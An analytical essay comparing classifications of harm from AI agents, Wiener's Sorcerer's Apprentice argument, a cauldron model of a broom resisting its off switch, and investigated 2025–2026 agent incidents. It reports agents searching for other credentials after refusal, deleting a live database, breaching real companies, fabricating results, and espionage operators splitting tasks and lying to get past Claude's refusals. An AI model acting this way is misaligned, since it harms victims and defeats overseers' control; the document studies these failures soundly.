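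Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager: it understands the user's goal and is trying to help, but goes further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as taking a shared resource for a test one. A prompt injection may have led it to act for an attacker. Or the model may be misaligned, which in the standard case means it pursues its own goal. Anthropic reports that it does not currently see misaligned models in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

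On this list, the disk-space agent is overeager because it had no goal of its own and was trying to free space, as instructed. Under DeepMind's definition, it is misaligned because it knowingly did harm that its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's incident log contains a more ordinary example of this conduct. An agent was refused access partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. Suppose such an agent found a token, knew it was meant for another job, and damaged someone's data with it. Anthropic would call this overeager, while DeepMind would call it misalignment.

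Anthropic's statement that it does not see misaligned models could therefore be true under its own definition, but it would be false under DeepMind's if any of the overeager actions were knowing and did harm. Anthropic is open about this, since it states its definition and describes the overeager behaviour in the same post. But comparing two companies' claims about misalignment requires comparing their definitions first.

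The case for DeepMind's wider category is that an agent does not treat a boundary as binding if it knowingly crosses it for a good reason. Such an agent might cross a more important boundary if it became more capable and had a better reason. Controls designed for an untrusted insider would also restrain it, whatever its motives.

The case for Anthropic's narrower category is that overeager agents and agents with their own goals have to be detected differently. Overeager actions involve no hostile reasoning and look like sensible problem-solving, so a search for hidden goals would find nothing. Anthropic's division seems more useful to an engineer who has to correct the behaviour, but its use of "misaligned" is riskier in public statements, because many people will take "no misalignment" to mean that the models stay within their limits.

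Overeagerness and honest mistakes are hard to separate even in Anthropic's examples. Anthropic attributes one deletion of code branches (parallel versions of a project) to a "misinterpreted instruction", which sounds like a mistake, but lists the incident as overeager. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a shared computing cluster, chose the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it. The agent may have chosen the wrong job, and it also made a decision it should have left to the user. Lim and Neo's exception for false beliefs would help only if someone could establish what the agent believed.

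The classifier can block an unauthorised action without knowing why the agent attempted it. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk it into approving a bad action. In a test on 52 real overeager actions, the classifier let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" a proposed code change, for instance, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. Stopping an action in time therefore requires knowing what was authorised, while the agent's state of mind matters mainly afterwards, when someone has to decide what to retrain.

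### The operator's intent

Outsiders who suffer the harm cannot see the scope or the state of mind. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) examines how a victim can trace an agent to the account that runs it, and sorts harm by what the operator intended. Many operators rent their models from a vendor, which logs every request. The paper proposes that an authority place distinctive text where the agent will read it, then ask the vendor to search its logs for that text.

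The operator's intent determines what sort of text will work. An operator who means no harm has no reason to filter what the agent reads, so an unusual reference number is enough. A malicious operator might rewrite incoming text to remove such markers, and the authority would then have to use features the agent needs for its task, such as topic and style.

The classification divides intentional harm by target: computer systems, individuals, groups, shared resources and other AI systems. It divides unintentional harm by where the failure began.

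- Agent-side failures include misreading a goal and "capability overreach". In one example, an agent told to reduce cancellations discovers that guilt-laden messages work and goes on to harass customers.
- Operator-side failures include endless retries, overbroad instructions such as "resolve all complaints", and out-of-scope actions. A badly configured price-monitoring agent might send another company's server millions of queries an hour.
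- Environment-side failures include prompt injection.

Overreach appears twice, as capability overreach on the agent's side and as out-of-scope action on the operator's. The disk-space agent could fit either category, because the technician's order set no limit and the agent kept deleting after it had freed enough space. Choosing one means deciding who was more at fault, which is often what is in dispute. But unlike most of the other schemes, this classification names faulty stopping conditions and overbroad instructions as causes.

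Sorting by the operator's intent also means that if a misaligned AI system pursued a harmful goal of its own, the harm would count as "unintentional", since no operator wanted it. For this reason, Chocron and colleagues discuss the OpenAI agent that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 under unintentional failures. This classification causes no problem for their purpose, because the operator would have no motive to hide. Prompt injection also counts as unintentional under this scheme, although an attacker planned it. DeepMind might well count the same attack as misuse, because its longer account of misuse covers any human who deliberately uses the system to cause harm.

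### A risk budget for each cause

A classification has to meet a stricter standard when someone assigns probabilities to its categories. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, which wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people.

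The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Barrett and colleagues split the allowance first by whether a human acted with malice, and then split the part without malice between scheming and mistake:

1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (scheming) + 1/40,000 (mistake) = 1/10,000

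These numbers are a budget, and nobody has estimated the actual risks. Barrett and colleagues describe the case as unfinished and list deriving the overall target as an open problem. They develop only the scheming branch in detail and leave malice and mistakes to separate safety cases. Within scheming, their draft allocates the full 1 in 40,000 to harm through the robots' code, which leaves nothing for harm the agent might do directly to RobotCorp's own systems. They note that they have yet to set these shares.

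The sum is based on the assumption that each harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch. Barrett and colleagues assign a scenario with several causes to the dominant one, though they have not tested this rule on mixed cases. Overlap would not make the total too low as long as each branch counts everything that belongs to it, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. Counting a scenario in two branches only makes the estimate more cautious, but leaving a scenario out of every branch could make it too low.

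Overreach may be a separate category of harm. Barrett and colleagues define scheming as "intentionally and covertly pursuing an objective misaligned with RobotCorp's intentions". Suppose RobotCorp's agent openly switches off a slow safety test, records this in its log, and meets its deadline. The robot then injures two people. No human acted with malice, and the agent wasn't scheming because it wasn't covert. If it knew what the test was for, it didn't make a mistake in the ordinary sense either.

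The simplest repair is to define "mistake" as everything that remains after malice and scheming. The probabilities then add up correctly, but the mistake branch has to include violations that competent agents commit knowingly, so its safety case will need more than tests for errors. If the branch covers only errors, the total allowance is 1/10,000 + *p*, where *p* is the probability of harm from open overreach, and nobody has argued that *p* is small.

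Barrett and colleagues compared the draft with British government guidance on human insiders and found that the draft also omitted the risk of an agent helping a malicious outsider reach company data. They explain that a separate case covers misuse, but add that in real engineering such an omission might indicate a poor choice of risks to examine. An insider and an outsider may also work together without either fully realising it, which makes any rule about dominant causes hard to apply.

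### Degrees of loss of control

Some researchers sort by the size of the harm before considering its cause. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found that they conflict. Some, including the one in an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report, require that people have no clear way to regain control, while the one in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily require this. Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt.

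A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and it costs too little for American agencies to treat it as a national event. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. Stix and colleagues derived these three degrees by plotting 12 scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a stand-in for severity, and they warn that the boundaries are not exact.

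The loss of the customer folder would be a deviation whether or not the agent knew what it was deleting. If the same agent had been following the same instruction to clear space on the computers that run a national power grid, the event might have been a bounded loss of control. An official can use these degrees to decide how urgently to respond, but an engineer can learn little from them about what went wrong.

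Stix and colleagues discuss causes separately. They expect society to give AI systems enough access that a single trigger could lead to loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", which they argue might occur even if someone solved alignment completely.

Their advice for the present doesn't depend on which it is. They recommend looking at where an organisation uses a system, what the system could affect from there, and what it has permission to do, then cutting its permissions to the minimum the task needs. An agent able to delete only temporary files could not have deleted the customer folder, whatever its reasoning. The limit would have been less effective against the vengeful employee, who could have deleted the folder himself.

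### Legal definitions

Legislators have to decide who owes a duty, so legal definitions depend more on documents, oversight and consequences than on what a system knew. The EU's AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions it specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must assess the risks from both.

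The Act's definition of misuse, unlike DeepMind's, doesn't require ill will. The office manager who set an e-mail tool to tidy an archive misused it under this definition if the provider should have foreseen that people would use it that way. If the developer sold the agent for maintaining servers, the technician didn't misuse it, and the overnight deletion would be a risk of using the product as intended. For a high-risk system, the provider would have to manage that risk and could not simply blame the customer.

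California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, comes closer to covering unbounded autonomy. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Another is a model evading the control of its developer or user. As Stix and colleagues note, the law also counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident" that developers must report, but only if it causes death or bodily injury.

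New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model that acts with no meaningful human intervention and whose conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did the same. Amendments agreed later brought the Act closer to California's law.

Both states thus include lack of oversight in the definition, matching the opening section's distinction between overreach and unbounded autonomy. The comparison with human crimes makes state of mind relevant again. Theft requires an intent to steal, so a court would have to decide what the imagined human knew and wanted, and the agent's written reasoning would be the obvious evidence. The customer folder case is far too minor for either law to apply.

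A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 sets a much lower threshold for loss of control. Its definition, which Stix and colleagues reproduce, includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The last item in the definition is unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, and it is unclear whether the earlier items must also be harmful to humanity. If not, any overreach is a loss of control, including the deletion of one customer folder.

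### The disk-space agent in each scheme

The table places the agent that knew what the customer folder was and deleted it anyway to complete its task.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues | Cause, intent and timing | AI, after deployment; intentional if the agent's own expectation counts |
| Chin | Separate dimensions, including competence | AI and competent, with intent judged separately |
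| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions or systemic risks | Malfunction |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Who had bad intent and what the system knew | Misalignment |
| Anthropic | Why the agent acted | Overeager behaviour |
| Chocron and colleagues | The operator's intent, then where the failure began | Unintentional harm, on the agent's side or the operator's |
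| Barrett and colleagues | Human malice, scheming or mistake | Mistake if that means everything left over; otherwise nowhere |
| Stix and colleagues | Severity and persistence | Deviation |
| EU AI Act | The purpose set by the provider | A risk of intended use, not misuse |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Oversight, type of conduct and scale | Below the threshold |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Departure from instructions, rules or intended scope | Loss of control, on a literal reading |

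## The Sorcerer's Apprentice as an argument about machines, 1960 to 2017

Modern classifications disagree mainly about what an agent knew or intended when it caused harm. Norbert Wiener's argument from the Sorcerer's Apprentice avoids that dispute because it holds even for a machine that knows and intends nothing. It concerns whether the people who start a machine can still stop it once they see what they have asked for.

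### Speed, irrevocability and the wrong purpose

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, puts his conclusion in one long conditional sentence. Suppose we use a machine that we cannot interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to get the information in time. Then we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The argument has three premises:

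1. The machine acts faster than people can intervene.
2. Nobody can undo what it has done.
3. The purpose people gave the machine differs from the purpose they had in mind.

Harm follows when a machine is fast, its work can't be reversed, and its purpose is badly stated. Removing any one of these conditions usually prevents the harm. People can correct a slow machine while it works. If they can reverse what it does, a badly stated purpose only wastes some time and annoys them. If the purpose is exactly right, a machine can be good even though it is fast and its work is irreversible.

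By speed, Wiener means speed compared with human understanding. He grants that people may be able to work out eventually why any machine behaved as it did, but says this is no help if they manage it long after the job is over. In symbols that he does not use, people can prevent the damage only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(stop) < t(damage)

Any of the three times on the left can be too long. Wiener's driver hits a wall because he cannot react quickly enough. His bottle factory runs at maximum productivity but isn't fast in the ordinary sense, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles. An off switch does not help someone who does not know that it is time to press it. Wiener compares the owner's situation to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no signal about where his limbs are, so he can't stand up.

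Wiener introduces the apprentice here, though the factory is a better illustration. The boy knows the broom should stop but doesn't know the word to stop it, and Wiener imagines him searching his master's spell books and drowning before he finds the page. In the disk-space case, the delay was in noticing the problem, which took all night.

A mousetrap is also fast and irrevocable, but Wiener argued that learning machines pose a further problem because their designers cannot foresee the means they will use, which makes it much harder to check a purpose in advance. His evidence came from programs that played draughts. A simple program scored each legal move using fixed weights for features such as the number of pieces and their mobility. A learning program also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer.

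The program's play is good evidence of unforeseen tactics but weak evidence of danger, since it only moved pieces on a board. Wiener was worried about nuclear war. A machine that decided when to launch missiles could not learn from real wars, because humanity would not survive enough of them. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning left out something the country cared about, the machine might choose a strategy that won under those rules but destroyed the country.

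Wiener adds other tales in which, he says, magic is literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum as compensation when his son dies in factory machinery. The *Arabian Nights* tale of the fisherman and the genie does not belong on the list, because its danger comes from malice. The genie has vowed to kill the man who frees him, and wording a wish more carefully would not have protected the fisherman.

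### The missing handle

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener centres the argument on literal-mindedness. Magic, he writes, "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expects the same of machines that learn. A machine that plays a war game to win will pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless the programmer includes survival in the definition of victory.

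The book also explains why ordinary wishes seldom end this way. People usually get what they want through feedback. They take a step, compare the result with what they expected, and turn back if it looks wrong, so they never have to state the whole wish in advance. A designer who builds the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished removes this protection and has to foresee every stage. Wiener says he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree.

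The apprentice's order would have been harmless if he had been carrying the water himself, because he would have stopped when the tub was full without needing to be told. Once he delegated the work, nobody supplied that unstated condition. The technician's order to free disk space would likewise have been a good instruction for a human colleague.

Wiener considers "failsafe" devices necessary but insufficient. Engineers can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks down, because they know that pumps can explode. The method works much less well against a danger that nobody has recognised. He prefers to keep a person in the process. In machine translation, for example, he would have an expert linguist choose among alternative versions of each sentence, so that criticism begins before the translation is finished. He gives the same advice for machines that help doctors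 with diagnosis.

The 1964 book also says a good deal about misuse, which the 1960 article mostly leaves aside. Wiener uses the word "sorcery" for the use of great powers for base ends, including personal profit and nuclear war. He also describes managers he calls gadget worshippers, who like machines because they obey without talking back. He suspects that machines appeal to these managers partly because they can blame the machine for a disastrous decision. He compares this to loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks so that each man can believe he did not fire a fatal shot.

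This connects two sources of harm that the classifications in the last two sections mostly keep apart. A human subordinate might refuse an evil order or question a foolish one. Replacing him with a machine that does neither helps a malicious manager get his way and leaves a careless one without a warning. The four sources may be distinct causes and still all depend on the same safeguard being missing.

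### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the draughts program, objected to the conclusions Wiener drew from it. His reply appeared in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of it. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". Apart from an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He said that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

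Wiener's conclusion does not require the machine to have a will. The danger comes from a machine acting quickly and irrevocably on a wrong purpose that people gave it. Samuel's account makes this danger easier to understand. If a machine carries out only its programmer's stated intentions, anything the programmer forgot to state has no effect on it. Likewise, the son's life had no effect on how the monkey's paw granted the wish, because the wish did not mention it.

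In the disk-space case, the technician intended to free space, and deleting large folders follows from that by rules that someone built into the agent. On Samuel's account, deleting the customer folder is therefore one of the "subsidiary intentions" derived from a human intention. That may be true, but the technician did not want the folder deleted and would have forbidden it if asked. Wiener's argument is about consequences like this, which follow from a person's intentions without being intended.

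Wiener had anticipated the objection. His article opens by rejecting the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it, because people take it to mean that they can always interfere. That doesn't follow, even if the belief is true. The apprentice put into the broom everything that came out of it, and he still couldn't stop it. In 1964 Wiener conceded that Samuel had "in one sense" built all of the draughts program's skill into it. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen each new habit, he should have had no trouble winning, and for a while he lost rather consistently. Wiener adds that Samuel was no expert at the game and beat the program after a little more instruction.

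Samuel's reply works better against other parts of the 1960 article. Wiener also discussed Samuel Butler's Victorian prediction that machines would take control of mankind, and compared an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his Roman master. Those passages, like the murderous genie, do suggest a rival with plans of its own, so a reader could easily have concluded that Wiener feared a rebellion. The press also confused literal obedience with rebellion. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* feature, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice alongside Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science fiction, although the broom had no feelings, let alone the monster's hatred of its maker.

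Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he held that view for the rest of his career. In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later worries as an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings. Yet he endorsed as still valid the older paper's conclusion that the danger of machines comes from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form, not from an independent will. That conclusion is very close to Wiener's 1960 argument, without the images of the slave and the genie.

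The remaining disagreement is about classification. Samuel attributes a machine's behavior either to what people put into it or to malfunction, so he treats the flood as the programmer's mistake and doesn't count unbounded autonomy as a separate source of harm. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but as advice it amounts to telling programmers to specify their purposes completely. Wiener argues in his discussion of feedback that people have rarely had to do this and aren't good at it, so he would also give them a way to intervene while the machine is running.

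### A duplicate that would not die

Computer engineers later named a fault in a real system after the apprentice. The Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP) is a simple set of rules for copying a file between computers over a network. The sender divides the file into numbered blocks and sends them one at a time, waiting for the receiver to return an acknowledgement with the same number before sending the next block. Because networks sometimes lose packets, each side uses a timer and resends its last packet if no reply arrives in time.

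As a seemingly sensible precaution, the 1981 specification also let a computer that received an old duplicate packet respond by resending its current one. This rule causes trouble when the network delays an acknowledgement without losing it.

1. The sender transmits block 5. The receiver gets it and returns acknowledgement 5, which is slow to arrive.
2. The sender's timer runs out, so it transmits block 5 again.
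3. The receiver acknowledges the second copy as well, and two copies of acknowledgement 5 are now on their way.
4. The late acknowledgement arrives, and the sender transmits block 6.
5. The other copy arrives. The sender responds to this duplicate by transmitting its current block, so block 6 goes out a second time.
6. The receiver acknowledges both copies of block 6, and the two acknowledgements make the sender transmit block 7 twice.

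The doubling continues to the end of the file unless the network loses one of the packets. In a file of 1,000 blocks, a single late acknowledgement at block 5 causes 996 unnecessary data transmissions. Crowded networks usually cause the delay, and the extra packets crowd the network further, which can delay more acknowledgements and produce more copies.

*Requirements for Internet Hosts* (1989), a standards document edited by Robert Braden, calls this the "Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome" and requires a one-line fix: the sender must never resend its current block because of a duplicate acknowledgement. The extra acknowledgement at step 5 then has no effect, and the doubling stops. The sender still resends lost packets when its timer expires.

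The name fits the multiplication of packets, since the retransmission meant to repair a loss creates a second stream, much as the apprentice's hatchet made a second broom. But TFTP differs from the fable in a way that matters for Wiener's argument, because its purpose was right and the fault was in a rule for achieving it. Both computers were programmed to deliver one file, the job had a definite end, and if the transfer finished at all, the file arrived intact.

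If the transfer completes, the four questions in the opening section have the same answers here as for the disk-space agent. Nobody wanted the congestion, and nobody used the protocol for anything but copying files. The copying succeeded, but to an extent that nobody had authorised, and no person was watching individual packets. Most engineers would still call it a bug, and they would be right that the designers made an error in the specification. The programs, however, followed that specification correctly. Unbounded behaviour therefore requires neither intelligence nor an ambitious goal, and some of it is easy to fix once someone finds the cause.

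### The cauldron

In the 2010s, people worried about advanced AI took up Wiener's concerns and put the fable in mathematical terms. *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes the strong overlap between Wiener's article and the forum's own debates. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, gave the clearest statement in a 2017 talk, *Ensuring Smarter-than-Human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. He used the Disney version, in which Mickey Mouse wants a broom to fill a cauldron.

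Suppose Mickey programs the broom with a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, and the broom always takes the action with the highest expected score. An expected score is an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Here it equals the chance that the cauldron is full, because the only scores are 1 and 0. The goal sounds modest because a full cauldron already gets the maximum score and a flood adds nothing to it.

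The difficulty is that the broom can never be quite certain. It might have misread the water level, or the cauldron might leak. The following numbers are illustrative and are not taken from Soares. Let the chance that the cauldron is full after *n* buckets be

P(n) = 1 − 10^−n

so that it is 90 per cent after one bucket, 99 per cent after two and 99.9 per cent after three. The gain from one more bucket is

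P(n + 1) − P(n) = 10^−n − 10^−(n+1) = 0.9 × 10^−n

This number shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. If fetching a bucket carries no penalty, the next one is always worth fetching, so the broom never stops. The program causes a flood without any rule that calls for one, because no chance of success counts as good enough for it to stop.

Now suppose that Mickey charges the broom 0.001 for each bucket.

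| Buckets fetched | Chance that the cauldron is full | Gain from the next bucket | Expected score after charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.00009 | 0.9959 |

The third bucket adds 0.009, more than the penalty of 0.001, so the broom fetches it. A fourth would add only 0.0009, less than the penalty, so the broom stops at three. Even a penalty of one millionth would stop it after six. On these assumptions, a very small penalty is enough to prevent the endless fetching in the story.

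But Mickey has penalized only the use of buckets. Once the cauldron is full, any more water spills onto the floor. Suppose the sorcerer's manuscripts are lying there, any spill will ruin them, and Mickey would count their loss as −10. There is a 0.99 chance that the cauldron is full before the third bucket, so three buckets are worth about −8.9 to Mickey, and he would much rather the broom had stopped after one. The broom still calculates a value of 0.996 because its calculation leaves out the manuscripts.

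A penalty for using buckets can even make matters worse. Suppose the broom could also knock down the wall between the workshop and the river, which would fill the cauldron with probability 0.9999 and use no buckets. That plan scores 0.9999, higher than any plan that uses buckets, so the broom knocks down the wall. Mickey could add a penalty for damaging walls, then one for manuscripts, then one for whatever the broom damages next. A general penalty for damage would be better, but it requires deciding what counts as a change, the same problem Amodei and colleagues had with the impact budget for their cleaning robot.

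An off switch does not remove the problem, because the broom can gain by keeping Mickey from using it. If Mickey switches the broom off after one bucket, its expected score stays at 0.899. If it carries on to three buckets, the score will be 0.996. Keeping Mickey from the switch can therefore add up to 0.097 to the score, and if an available action does this while lowering the score by less than it adds, the program will select it. Once the broom has fetched all three buckets, it gains nothing by resisting, because it was going to stop anyway. If fetching buckets carried no penalty, it would always gain by resisting.

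Soares's broom resists being switched off, but not out of fear or malice toward Mickey. Samuel could correctly call this resistance a subsidiary intention that follows from Mickey's own instructions. Soares goes further than Wiener, whose machines escape control only because people are too slow or too ill-informed. His broom may block the switch even when Mickey is standing beside it and knows exactly what is wrong.

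If Mickey gave the broom full marks for being off, it would do best to switch itself off at once, since 1 is more than 0.996 and the cauldron could stay empty. He might instead set the reward for being off equal to whatever the broom could expect by carrying on, so that the switch made no difference to its score. The broom would then have no reason to block the switch, but it would also have no reason to keep it working. Soares and colleagues examined proposals of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015) and did not find one that solved the whole problem.

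### From a possible flood to a likely one

The cauldron model proves that a system may destroy things people value in the course of a modest task, without malice or malfunction, if it always chooses the action with the highest expected score, its score leaves those things out, and it can reach them. This refutes the view, which Samuel seemed to hold, that a machine without a will cannot be dangerous in this way. The arithmetic does not show whether a particular machine meets these conditions.

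The result also depends on invented numbers. If the broom's estimate of the chance that the cauldron was full rose more slowly, reaching 1 − 1/(n + 1) after *n* buckets, the same penalty of 0.001 per bucket would stop it after 31 buckets instead of three. For a real system, an engineer would also have to find out whether it maximises anything at all.

Many machines can do the broom's job of filling a container with water without maximising anything. An ordinary toilet cistern has a float that rises with the water and closes a valve at a set level. It doesn't calculate the probability that the cistern is full or seek further confirmation. It can still fail, so plumbers fit an overflow pipe, a failsafe of the sort Wiener approved of, against a well-understood danger. The story of the apprentice depends as much on how the sorcerer's spell works as on what the apprentice asked for.

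Stories are an even poorer guide to frequency than models, because people select them for their endings. Nobody would have remembered a ballad about a broom that filled the bath and stopped. TFTP is better evidence, since the fault was real and engineers could trace it packet by packet, but we can't infer from the syndrome's name what share of transfers it affected. Someone would have had to count the transfers that went well, too.

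Samuel came close to making this objection in 1981. Wiener had died in 1964, and Samuel thought it a pity that he had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done a great deal of good. This reply was stronger than the one about the will because it concerned what machines had done. But Samuel was judging the computers of 1981, few of which could do much irreversible damage while unattended.

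## What investigated incidents show

In 2025 and 2026, AI agents broke into companies, erased a business's database and cancelled strangers' places at a gym. In the best-documented cases, investigators could read the commands an agent ran and the reasoning it wrote beforehand, which is more evidence than is usually available after a human error.

Records like these are good evidence of the order of events in an incident and how its causes combined. They can't show how often such incidents happen, because people investigate the runs that went wrong and ignore the rest. Another limitation is that much of what the public knows about three of the five cases below comes from the company that built the agent, which chose what to publish.

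The table applies the four questions from the opening section to each case, and the reasons for the answers follow.

| Case | 1. Wanted | 2. Outside purpose | 3. Failure | 4. Unauthorised and unstoppable success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude (2025) | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| Anthropic's hacking tests (2026) | No | No | Yes | No |
| PocketOS database (April 2026) | No | No | Yes, if the agent misjudged what it was deleting | Yes, if it knew |
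| Gym booking (August 2026) | No sign of it | No | Yes, if the agent misread the bookings | Yes, if it knew |
| Hugging Face (July 2026) | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Spies who kept the important decisions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

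The group gave Claude most of the espionage work, from finding weaknesses to copying data and sorting it by intelligence value. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful work, so the operators falsely claimed to work for security firms testing defences and divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also chose the targets, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. Anthropic bases its percentages on the pattern of requests, which peaked at several a second. This pattern strongly suggests that nobody was typing the commands, but it is weak evidence about who made the decisions.

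The campaign was a clear case of malice and misuse. The agent was highly autonomous and worked alone for hours, but its autonomy was not unbounded, because the operators wanted the results and approved each major escalation. Anthropic could also stop the campaign, and did so over ten days by banning accounts as it found them, although some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

Claude's failures helped the victims. It often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A more accurate Claude would have been more useful for espionage, so reducing error can increase the harm from malice.

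Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it cannot see the group's other tools. It also uses the case to argue that defenders need the same capabilities. Neither fact is much reason to doubt the main account, but readers have to rely largely on Anthropic's word for the attribution and the percentages.

### Practice attacks on real companies

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in capture-the-flag exercises, where the attacker proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. The targets are supposed to be simulated and the environment closed. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that a "configuration error" in 2026 left some of these environments open to the internet, and Claude models gained access to the live systems of three organisations.

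Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model were each involved in a different exercise. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that all three mistakenly assumed they were still in a simulation. As in the wrong-folder case, but on a larger scale, the agents had permission to act on one target and acted on another. They were allowed to attack a practice target, but attacked a real one that they took for part of the exercise.

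If the models really assumed that what they found was part of the exercise, Lim and Neo's exception for false beliefs applies, and the people who set up the tests are mainly at fault. An agent in a hacking exercise has good reason to make that assumption. But the account of what the models believed comes from Anthropic, which developed them, and a developer would rather find that its models were mistaken than reckless.

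Nobody stopped these attacks while they were happening. The earliest dates from April, but Anthropic went looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Anthropic's staff began reading the records on 23 July, suspended all cyber tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The company had therefore held evidence of the earliest break-in for about three months before anyone looked. Two of the three organisations attacked had not noticed either, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

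The answer to the fourth question is still no, because breaking into the wrong organisation is a failure at the task. But an investigator who classified the case as an error and closed it would fix the configuration and might not read the records. An outside partner had helped with the evaluations, but Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews, and disclosed a fourth case in September.

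PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 runs. The three incidents amount to one in about 47,000 runs, but this rate doesn't measure how often Claude attacks strangers, because the total presumably includes many runs in which the environment was properly closed and the agent couldn't reach anyone.

### A database and a gym booking

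The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is harder to classify. The agent was working on a migration (moving software or data from one set-up to another). Few people would read such a request as permission to delete a live database, so the deletion fell outside what the agent was authorised to do.

Whether the deletion was also an error depends on what the agent believed about the data. If it believed it was clearing a disposable test copy, the incident resembles the wrong-folder case. If it knew the database was live and deleted it to get past an obstacle, this was clear overreach. The agent might also have guessed without checking. Lim and Neo's exception fits this possibility poorly, because an agent that hasn't looked doesn't quite hold a false belief. We would call this recklessness in a person. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't settle which of the three happened, because a language model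 can write a plausible account of any of them.

The backup shared a volume with the database, so anything that destroyed one could destroy both. A separate backup, or a rule requiring a person to approve deletions, would have limited the damage regardless of what the agent believed.

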